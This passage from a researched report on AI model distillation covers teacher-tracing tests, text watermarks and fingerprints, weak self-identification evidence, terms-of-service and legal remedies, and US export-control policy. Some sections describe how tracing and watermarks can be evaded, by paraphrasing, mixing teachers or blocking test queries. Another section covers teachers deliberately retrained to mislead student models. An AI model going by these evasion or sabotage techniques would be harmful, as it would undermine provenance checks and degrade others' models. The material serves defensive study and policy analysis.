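Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three disputed or unknown cases. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with its preview version from November 2024, it had moved furthest toward DeepSeek-R1, which came out between the two versions. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ on R1's answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies, so this would be distillation within one country.

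For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The team also ran a test based on characters outside the basic set on an English keyboard, such as "•", which o1 and its successor o3 use unusually often. They gave each model o1's answers both as written and with those characters replaced by codes such as "\u2022", then measured how much the replacement raised the model's loss relative to the reference. The increase was 0.937 in R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 in four students the team had trained on o1's answers. In American models that probably never learned from o1, it was mostly near zero and at most 0.037.

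This is suggestive, but the size of R1's gap is hard to interpret. The researchers compared each of their own students with the exact model it had started from, but they compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model. Anything that taught DeepSeek's models to use such characters in the meantime, including web pages containing ChatGPT text, would widen the gap. The comparison between two generations of Google's Gemma gives some support for this, because one of the newer models produced the gap of 0.037 even though the researchers had no reason to think Google had distilled o1.

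GPT-OSS shows how the method can mislead. The test ranked R1 and the QwQ preview as the top teachers for this OpenAI model. OpenAI had no suitable earlier open model, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which is many years older. They suggest that o1 could have influenced GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ. If so, R1 may have ranked highly because it writes out its full reasoning, while o1, the likelier source, hides it. They call this conclusion "highly uncertain" and describe all three cases as preliminary.

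The paper has a co-author at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation. Others can repeat the tests using the published code, and the paper's cautious wording on R1 does not read like an attempt to support OpenAI's complaint.

### Tracing single sentences

A distilled model writes only partly in its teacher's manner. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sort the sentences in a student's reasoning. For each sentence, the method computes the probability that the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation would each write it at that point.

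Suppose a distilled student stops partway through a problem and writes, "Let me check this with a smaller number." If the teacher and the distilled student both assign the sentence a high probability, but the original student, before distillation, does not, the sentence came from the teacher. It was the student's own if only the original and distilled students assign it a high probability. Sentences that both the teacher and the original student would have written fall into two further groups, depending on whether distillation made them more likely.

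In experiments with R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B as teachers for several Qwen students, the students wrote teacher-originated sentences on new problems, and these sentences correlated with better performance. The method is designed to explain what a known teacher contributed, not to identify an unknown one. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, so only Anthropic could use it with Claude as the teacher.

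### Marks in the teacher's answers

A company that expects others to distill its model can hide a watermark in the model's answers. The watermark replaces the random numbers the model uses to draw each token with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a common version. The key gives each possible token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of

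$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the token's normal probability. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5 and the key gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Their values are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the model writes "overcast". After other words the key would give different numbers, and over many sentences each word appears as often as it normally would. To detect the mark, the investigator adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in a text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while marked text scores higher because the model favored tokens with high numbers. "Overcast" adds 2.3.

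A student trained on marked text can learn some of this pattern. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, used a 14-billion-parameter teacher to write marked solutions to mathematics problems and trained a small Qwen model on about 2,400 of them. They then fed the solutions back to the student, recorded the token it ranked most likely at each position and scored those predictions with the key. The p-value, the probability of such a strong pattern in a student that had not learned from marked text, was about $10^{-110}$. The student's score on school mathematics rose by 15 points, so the marked solutions were still useful training data. Google's watermark, SynthID, also passed to a student.

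Anthropic uses a version of SynthID for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on August 14, states that future Claude models will mark their text everywhere, in order to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic does not present the mark as a defense against distillation, and it has several weaknesses for that purpose:

- The exchanges that Anthropic has counted so far took place in July or earlier, before it introduced the mark.
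- The mark is sparse in code, where few tokens are interchangeable, and coding was one of the abilities that the accused companies wanted most.
- It contains nothing about the customer, so it can't show which account an answer came from.

People will also post marked Claude text online, and other developers will collect it for pretraining. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced this kind of test and could detect a mark when only 1 percent of a student's fine-tuning data carried it. A weak mark might therefore show only that a developer had scraped the web, although a strong pattern on the exact answers sent to suspicious accounts would be much harder to explain that way.

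Other researchers have designed marks specifically for students to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use the key to label part of the vocabulary "green" at each step, and have the teacher favor green tokens, especially those that a stand-in for the student already considers likely. The investigator later asks the suspect model to continue $n$ passages by one token and computes

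$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

where $g$ is the share of green tokens in its answers and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance. If chance would give 50 percent and the suspect produces 52 percent, 1,000 passages give a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence at all. With 10,000 passages it falls to 0.0003. This test needs only generated text, so it also works on a closed model, but the teacher has to distort its own answers slightly.

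A mark can also pass to a student through a teacher's grades, even though scores contain no wording to mark. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a grading model add 5 points out of 100 when an acceptable answer had a chosen feature, such as a certain style of quotation marks or one of two ways to structure a program, and subtract 5 when it had the opposite feature. When features were tested one at a time, the share of correct answers with the chosen feature was 6 to 65 percentage points higher for students trained on these scores than for students trained on unaltered ones. The final test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 unmarked models. A company that used this method would be giving slightly wrong grades, and its honest customers would receive them too unless it could single out the distillers.

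### Why a model's name for itself is weak evidence

Models from many countries name the wrong developer, but when a Chinese model identifies itself as Claude or ChatGPT, people often take it as proof that it was distilled from that model. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. Those that named Anthropic included models from Mistral and the American nonprofit AllenAI.

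A model's answer about its identity also depends on the wording of the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked which version of Claude it was, it typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which an earlier Gemini model claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

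Distillation can cause such claims, but as the OLMo results suggested, so can chatbot conversations in ordinary pretraining text. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on the evidence. Let $D$ mean that a developer trained on Claude's answers and $C$ that its model calls itself Claude:

$$P(D\mid C) = \frac{P(C\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C\mid D)\,P(D) + P(C\mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of developers trained on Claude's answers and that half of their models call themselves Claude. If the web contained no Claude conversations, perhaps 1 percent of other models would make the same claim. The probability of distillation would then be

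$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8} \approx 0.93$$

Now suppose that shared web text leads 25 percent of the other models to call themselves Claude:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

The claim raises the probability only from 20 to 33 percent. Asking the same model a hundred times would add little, because the same web text would produce the same answer each time. A different kind of evidence, such as a margin test, helps more. If the test points to Claude for 90 percent of the models that learned from Claude and 5 percent of the others, a positive result raises the probability from 33 to 90 percent. This assumes that web text does not also skew the margin test, and the Gemma result gives some reason to doubt that.

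The absence of a claim to be Claude is equally weak evidence, since a developer can delete every answer that mentions Claude or train its model to give another name. A service that calls itself Claude may also be forwarding requests to Claude. A tester who used Moonshot's service while it was doing this could have mistaken it for distillation.

### Cursor's Composer 2

A name in a model's output can still be a good lead, as when Kimi's name revealed the undisclosed origin of Cursor's Composer 2. Sina's *"这就是Kimi"!* (2026) ("This is Kimi!") reports that Cursor launched Composer 2 as an inexpensive, "self-developed" coding model that had outscored Claude Opus 4.6 in tests.

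The clue was more informative than a claim to be ChatGPT would have been, because Kimi is less prominent in English-language web text and Moonshot had published the weights, so Cursor could easily have used them. But the confirmation came from a co-founder's admission rather than an outside test of the model's weights. Cursor offers Composer 2 through its own product and has not released its weights.

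The origin mattered more over time. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and in November two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models in American companies. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's parent company told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk". Customers had not been told about this risk at launch.

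### Where tracing breaks down

Rawat and colleagues assume that a student had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. The US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok together. If a student had learned equally from two of them, both would score high with only a small margin between them, and the test might report no distillation.

If one model writes the answers and another paraphrases them, Rawat and colleagues do not know which of the two their method would identify. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite also removes Claude's watermark. Translation by a different model should remove it too. Rewriting is an ordinary step in preparing data, and the Shanghai researchers did it with o1's answers.

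Even a correct match is ambiguous when models are built on long chains of other models. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to read the public documentation of four open model releases, and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The training data of DR Tulu, an open research model, traced back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another research tool. The developers themselves did not know about some of the links. The count covers only what developers disclosed, and many uses of models, such as filtering data, leave little or no trace in the new model's weights.

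A developer's model can therefore inherit Claude's habits even if the developer never sent Claude a request. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, a test of Composer 2 might point to Claude too. Using Kimi K2.5 as the reference would exclude the habits Kimi already had, but only an investigator who knew of Kimi's connection to Composer 2 would know to do this.

Suspect models with closed weights are the hardest to trace. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs only text from the suspect model and token scores from the source model. Those scores are public for Kimi but private for Claude. The test also assumes that the suspect's owner doesn't detect the test questions or alter the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another text-based test, which required several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results, even on text taken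 directly from the source model. A company under suspicion could notice that many queries and block them.

### Origin and inherited values

A successful trace shows where some of a model's training came from, but not which values it inherited. For example, Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's distilled models, yet Naseh and colleagues found almost none of R1's political refusals and stock answers in them.

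Shared weights are not a reliable guide to a model's refusals either. Of the four Japanese models built on Qwen, two had lost its refusals and one had largely kept them.

The attribution tests can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure a teacher's political influence. Rawat and colleagues used mathematics and programming questions, where the answers clearly show a teacher's style but hardly any of its politics. Sentence tracing could come closer. Conmy's censored Llama student and its Qwen teacher both have public weights, so a researcher could compute how likely the teacher, the original Llama and the distilled student each were to write a particular false statement about China. If the statement were unlikely under the original Llama but likely under the other two, that would link a specific political answer to the teacher.

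Outsiders can't make that comparison for a closed product such as Composer 2. Customers who know it began as Kimi K2.5 have good reason to test its answers about China, in both Chinese and English, but Cursor's own training may have changed those answers in either direction.

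## Enforcing terms of service against foreign distillation

An American company that traces a foreign model back to its own still needs a rule that the developer broke and a way to enforce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' answers through contracts that bind only their customers. A company can close a customer's account on suspicion, but recovering money from a Chinese developer that bought the answers from a reseller would be much harder. In May 2026 Fudan University wrote that there was still no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property.

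### What the terms and licenses allow

Individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), and businesses that build on Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google's general terms (2026) cover all its services, and developers who connect their software to Gemini also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, still lists the ban on competing models in its *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Chinese open-weight models come with software licenses instead.

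| Source of the answers | Rule on training other models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No using answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | No using Claude "to train competing AI models" |
| Google, general terms | No using answers "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology" |
| Google, Gemini API | No using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" |
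| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT License; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 license; no ban on training |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT License; no ban on training, but very large commercial products must display Kimi's name |

Google's general terms are the strictest. Read literally, they would bar someone from training a simple spam filter on Gemini's answers. But the API terms take precedence where the two conflict, so a developer who pays for API access can probably train a model that doesn't compete with Gemini.

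Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists tools that customers may train on Claude's answers, such as programs that summarize text or sort content. Customers may not use the answers to train general-purpose chatbots. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, had a similar exception for models that classify data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them.

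The difference in wording between OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms could matter in a dispute. OpenAI restricts what customers do with answers, whereas Anthropic's contract restricts accessing Claude for a forbidden purpose. A company that collected Claude's answers during ordinary work, and only later decided to train on them, might argue that it never broke the contract. Anthropic's help page describes the ban more broadly, but an arbitrator might give the contract more weight.

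None of the three companies claims to own its models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer any rights they have in those answers to the customer, though Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms.

### How Inkling learned from Kimi

A Western company can therefore lawfully train on answers from many Chinese open-weight models, while building a competing model from GPT's or Claude's answers would break a contract. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", a Chinese model, to train Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. It pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then started post-training by fine-tuning it on the synthetic data. The fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing power, most of which went to reinforcement learning.

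Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* uses Inkling to illustrate the asymmetry. Sequoia names only Kimi K2.5 as the source of the data, but Thinking Machines refers to several models and doesn't say how much each contributed.

Inkling does not seem to have kept Kimi's constraints. Thinking Machines trained it to answer directly on subjects that may be censored. The company reports that Inkling did well on a propaganda and censorship test by Cognition, another AI company, but gives no figures. On a test of refusing dangerous requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0 percent and Kimi K2.5 54.1 percent. Later training may have outweighed whatever the Kimi data passed on. Measuring that would require training a second Inkling without the Kimi data.

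If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's abilities indirectly. Thinking Machines would probably not have broken Anthropic's terms, because it used a model that Moonshot had published for anyone to use.

The asymmetry comes from the decision to publish a model's weights, not the developer's nationality. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the model's license as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI also used for GPT-OSS, so Moonshot is allowed to train on either model. But American developers keep their strongest models closed, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

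Sequoia Capital proposes that American companies sell training rights to verified Western and allied firms. The licensed model could lag behind the newest one and exclude dangerous biology and hacking, and the seller could audit its use. Startups would gain a lawful alternative to Chinese models, which would also benefit Sequoia because it invests in startups. The licenses could require buyers to keep certain safeguards, which the sellers' standard terms don't do.

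### Closing accounts and sharing warnings

A provider's quickest response is to cut off access. Anthropic can suspend a customer it "reasonably believes" is violating its restrictions, without having to find out what happened to the answers. Unapproved resale and access from an unsupported country also break its terms, and Google prohibits fake accounts. Providers can often detect these violations in their own records.

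A suspended developer keeps the answers it already has. Anthropic's commercial terms don't require a former customer to delete those answers or a model trained on them. The developer can also return through new accounts, and a reseller can get around a regional block by sending requests from a permitted country.

Stricter checks make campaigns more expensive, but they also burden honest customers. A mistaken suspension could shut down a business that built its product on Claude, and Anthropic's terms exclude liability for the losses.

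A developer that one company blocks can switch to another company's models. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in early April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023 for safety research. If one company links a network address to a campaign, for example, the others can search for accounts using that address that would look harmless on their own.

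The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement already allowed the company, after suspending a customer, to share information about abusive content if this was reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party. But if one company wrongly flags a customer and shares that information, the customer could lose access to several models at once.

### What a provider could sue for

OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in a memo to lawmakers and in public reports, not in lawsuits. A provider that sued would have four main grounds, and all would be weaker if the developer bought the model's answers from a reseller.

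**Breach of contract** is the most direct claim against a developer that opened its own accounts, even under false names. The provider would have to link the accounts to the developer, as Anthropic says it did when it traced some to specific DeepSeek researchers. A developer that only bought transcripts never accepted the provider's terms. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI’s Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind people who get the answers from a customer. This is a blogger's opinion, but it fits the general rule that a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

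The provider could still pursue the reseller, because Anthropic bans both unapproved resale and helping others train a competing model. The provider could also accuse the developer of deliberately causing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the developer knew about the terms. A large AI company would struggle to deny knowing about them after a year of public accusations.

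Anthropic's terms could limit the damages. They exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a developer spent $200 through each of 25,000 accounts, the cap would be $5 million even if an arbitrator added the accounts together. California law generally does not let a contract shield someone from liability for fraud, so a separate fraud claim over the false accounts might avoid the cap. OpenAI protected itself better in its May 2025 business agreement, which removed the cap for willful misconduct and allowed claims for lost profits when a customer broke the usage restrictions.

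Anthropic's disputes with customers outside Europe go to an arbitrator in San Francisco. The arbitrator's award is easier to enforce in China than a US court judgment, because China belongs to the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, but has no similar treaty with the United States on court judgments. A Chinese court can still refuse to enforce an award that it considers contrary to public policy. The arbitrator also has no authority over a reseller's customer that never agreed to arbitration.

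A copyright claim doesn't depend on a contract, but it is weak. US law protects only works with a human author, and a model's answer to a routine coding request may not have one. If the customer contributed enough for the answer to be protected, the rights would normally belong to the customer. Anthropic could argue that a distiller never received any rights because it broke the terms, but it would first have to show that there were rights to transfer. The distiller could also cite the 2025 ruling in Anthropic's case that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use. Anthropic could reply that answers obtained through fake accounts were not lawfully acquired.

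Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's weights qualify, but distillation uses the model's answers instead, and the provider sells those to every customer. Anthropic's terms treat the answers as the customer's confidential information. US law also permits reverse engineering a product obtained honestly.

False identities weaken that defense, because misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret. The scale of collection may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that taking millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The strongest claim would concern hidden reasoning, which providers withhold and several of the accused firms tried to extract. The law can also apply to conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered it, as another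 appeals court held in 2024 in Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not violate the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose, so training on answers from a valid account is probably not a violation. A provider has a stronger claim if it has blocked a company and told it in writing to stay away, and the company then returns under false names. Someone who bought finished transcripts from a reseller never accessed the provider's computers, so the provider would need evidence that the buyer directed the reseller.

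A provider that sues would also face practical problems. Current methods of tracing a model to its teacher make too many errors with unfamiliar teachers to prove a case on their own, and the provider might have to reveal how it detects distillation campaigns. A US court can reach a company's American assets and customers, but it can't recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

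### Making answers harder to learn from

Providers can also make their answers less useful as training data. American companies usually hide a model's full reasoning or show only a summary, so a student model can't be trained on all the steps behind an answer. This also prevents honest customers from finding the step where an answer went wrong, and makes distillation harder for outsiders to trace. A developer can still use a closed model to grade its own model's work, which doesn't require seeing the reasoning.

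Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, tried a more aggressive defense. They retrained two teacher models so that students would learn badly from them. They used reinforcement learning to maximize

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + \eta\,D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the altered teacher, $\pi_T$ the original teacher and $\pi_C$ a small model that stands in for the student. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps the altered teacher close to the original. With $\eta = 1$, the third term rewards answers that the small model finds improbable. Setting $\eta = -1$ does the opposite and makes the teacher easier to learn from.

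For each answer $s$, the researchers computed the third term's reward as

$$\log \pi_\theta(s) - \log \pi_C(s)$$

Suppose the teacher gives two correct answers the same probability, $e^{-40}$. If the small model gives one a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the other $e^{-50}$, the rewards are 60 and 10. Training then favors the answer that the small model is less likely to give.

The altered teachers still did their tasks well, but their students did much worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Gemma-3-4B learned from the Gemma teacher and Qwen3-1.7B from the Qwen teacher.

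| Test and teacher | Original teacher | Altered teacher | Student before distillation | Student of original teacher | Student of altered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-12B | 63.9 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| General knowledge, Gemma-3-12B | 52.8 | 60.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 68.3 | 29.7 | 45.7 | 12.3 |

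The teachers probably improved because their retraining also rewarded correct answers. On these tests, the versions made easier to learn from scored 0.7 to 2.3 points higher than the protected versions, so the protection may have slightly lowered scores.

Some students of the altered teachers reached the right answer, kept rechecking it and then changed it to a wrong one. Given the same text up to that point, the teachers kept the right answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

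The defense harmed honest users more when Zhan and colleagues retrained the teachers on mathematics alone. The Qwen teacher's score fell from 65.5 to 48.2 percent on the general knowledge test and from 32.1 to 19.5 percent on a harder one. The Gemma teacher's score hardly changed on the first test and fell 2.6 points on the second. A provider using this defense would therefore have to check subjects outside the retraining data, or its customers might pay for a worse model.

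The experiment is only weak evidence that this defense would protect a model like Claude. The students learned from the teachers' token probabilities, which a developer collecting Claude's answers doesn't have. That developer could also discard strange answers or have another model rewrite them. The teachers were small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Retraining a teacher this way also usually takes more computation than training a student.

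### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics object that American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. According to Fudan University, authors accused Anthropic of downloading about 7 million pirated books. After Anthropic's February report on distillation, Elon Musk mocked the company, saying it was complaining about the theft of material it had stolen from human programmers. Musk's own company, xAI, has also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

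Critics can also point out that OpenAI may train its models on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, while those users may not train a competing model on its answers. Business customers get better terms. Anthropic does not train on their content, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to do so only with their explicit consent.

One reply is that customers agreed to the terms of service in exchange for access, whereas most authors never had a contract with an AI company. Distillation is therefore a clearer breach of contract, but authors can answer that nobody asked for their agreement. Another reply is that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, though authors have a similar complaint about AI-written books.

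The objection would probably not defeat a lawsuit over fake accounts. US courts can refuse some remedies to a plaintiff that has acted wrongly, but generally only if the misconduct is closely connected to the dispute. Pirated books have little to do with a Chinese developer's false registrations. The objection is more persuasive as an argument about what the law should allow. Sequoia Capital argues for wider lawful access to the leading companies' models because those companies all benefited from openly available data.

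### The terms do not protect a model's values

Anthropic's help page lists the loss of safeguards as one reason for restricting training on Claude's answers, but the restriction depends on whether the new model competes with Anthropic's own. A customer may train a summarization tool without preserving Claude's values, but may not train a competing chatbot even if it keeps every safeguard. Anthropic's separate usage policy limits what customers do with Claude, but it doesn't bind a developer that only bought transcripts of Claude's answers.

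The clauses that OpenAI and Google use to restrict training don't mention values. A foreign government or a user worried about lost safeguards couldn't enforce them, because Google's terms and OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement give no rights to outsiders.

The licenses of the Chinese models also don't require anyone to keep the models' political constraints. Perplexity and Microsoft didn't need DeepSeek's permission to train the censorship out of R1, and Moonshot's license doesn't let the company control how Inkling answers questions about China.

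## Export controls, sanctions and distillation

US officials have turned to export controls and sanctions because these can reach foreign developers that never accepted a contract. Existing controls mostly cover chips and the machines that make them. A bill to punish distillation itself cleared a House committee in April 2026 but had not become law by mid-November. The US does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese developer for distillation.

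### How answers substitute for chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to send their most powerful AI chips to China. The policy is meant to preserve a large American lead. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls, because Chinese companies can distill American models instead of training their own.

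A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model shows how large the saving can be:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The exchanges that Anthropic counted in February contain roughly 32 billion tokens, as estimated earlier. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on that many tokens would take about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.2 percent of the pretraining total.

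The developer still has to pay for pretraining. Much of the compute that distillation saves would have gone into searching for good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a task with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to find one solution to learn from. Suppose a student solves a hard coding task once in 100 attempts and a teacher once in two. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the student would have to generate a million tokens on average to find a solution, while the teacher would need only 20,000 and would generate them on the American company's chips.

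Answers from Claude are at best a partial substitute for chips, and Chinese developers still want chips of their own. A senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

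### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a company can export it by sending a message. A model's answer explaining how to manufacture an advanced chip could therefore require a license before it went to China.

An ordinary answer about Python or arithmetic would not need a US export license. The regulations require licenses mainly for technology on a published list, which doesn't include the general coding and reasoning that Chinese developers want from Claude. The provider doesn't export its chips or its model's weights either, since both stay in the data center. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department treated remote computing as a service and not as an export of the computer. A model's abilities can therefore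 move abroad without anyone exporting a controlled item.

The government briefly tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a license to send the unpublished weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to most countries. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

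That rule would have helped against the theft of weights, but a distiller never receives the weights. Its compute threshold is also a poor fit for distilled models. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount, and training on even a very large set of Claude's answers would add little to the total.

### Chips in overseas data centers

Chinese developers also used a more direct gap in chip controls by renting American chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, and sometimes carried their training data there on physical drives. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

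The rule could slow distillation indirectly, because training a student model takes computing power. But under the rule, a customer who sends questions to Claude probably does not count as renting the chips that produce the answers. So a developer with enough computing power of its own for fine-tuning could keep distilling.

Congress is close to tightening the chip controls further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill:

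- **AI Overwatch Act:** bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and targets remote access to advanced chips overseas.
- **Chip Security Act:** has the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported AI chips or checking inventories of them.
- **MATCH Act:** restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

None of the export controls, as Faisal describes them, covers a model's answers. If the controls work, they could make distillation more attractive, because a developer short of chips has more reason to learn from a model trained on someone else's chips.

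### The White House memorandum

The administration set out its distillation policy on April 23, 2026, in NSTM-4, Kratsios's memorandum to federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments. The government will tell American AI companies what it knows about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

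The memorandum creates no penalties, places no duties on private companies and, as Defense One (2026) points out, names no Chinese firm. It is also more measured about the effects of distillation than some later official statements. Kratsios wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times), although they can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a much lower cost. This is hard to reconcile with a US official's later statement to Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up.

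Other agencies acted quickly on parts of it. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July a top White House official publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The NSA, CISA and FBI shared details of the campaigns with the whole industry in their September advisory.

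Coordination between the companies has been harder. They had begun exchanging warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that they were holding back because they didn't know what antitrust law allowed competitors to share. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which assured companies that antitrust law did not prevent them from sharing technical warnings. Congress later wrote that assurance into law.

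Kratsios justified the policy partly on the grounds that distilled models lose safeguards and political neutrality. But none of the four commitments concerns a model's values, so an agency could carry out all of them without testing how a distilled model answers questions.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered a more forceful approach. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill's name for unauthorized distillation is a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without permission in order to train or improve another model. The person making the requests must also do at least one of the following:

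- get around an access control, such as a regional block or an identity check
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- violate terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's answers

Officials could infer the purpose from the circumstances. The bill lists the volume and pattern of requests, a focus on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, and a match between the requests and another model's development schedule. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model would fit several of these. Officials therefore would not need to prove from the finished model which model it was distilled from, but they would still need the American companies' private logs.

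The third condition would let American companies partly decide, through their own terms, what counts as an attack. The bill covers any foreign attacker, not only those in China or Russia, so a student in France who broke Google's general terms by training a spam filter on answers from Gemini's consumer app could meet the definition. The wording permits sanctions against that student, though they are unlikely.

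The definition may also be too narrow because it depends on querying the model. A developer that bought finished transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have sent a query. The bill separately covers foreign resellers that knowingly provide accounts to users in restricted countries, but a vendor that sells only transcripts provides no accounts.

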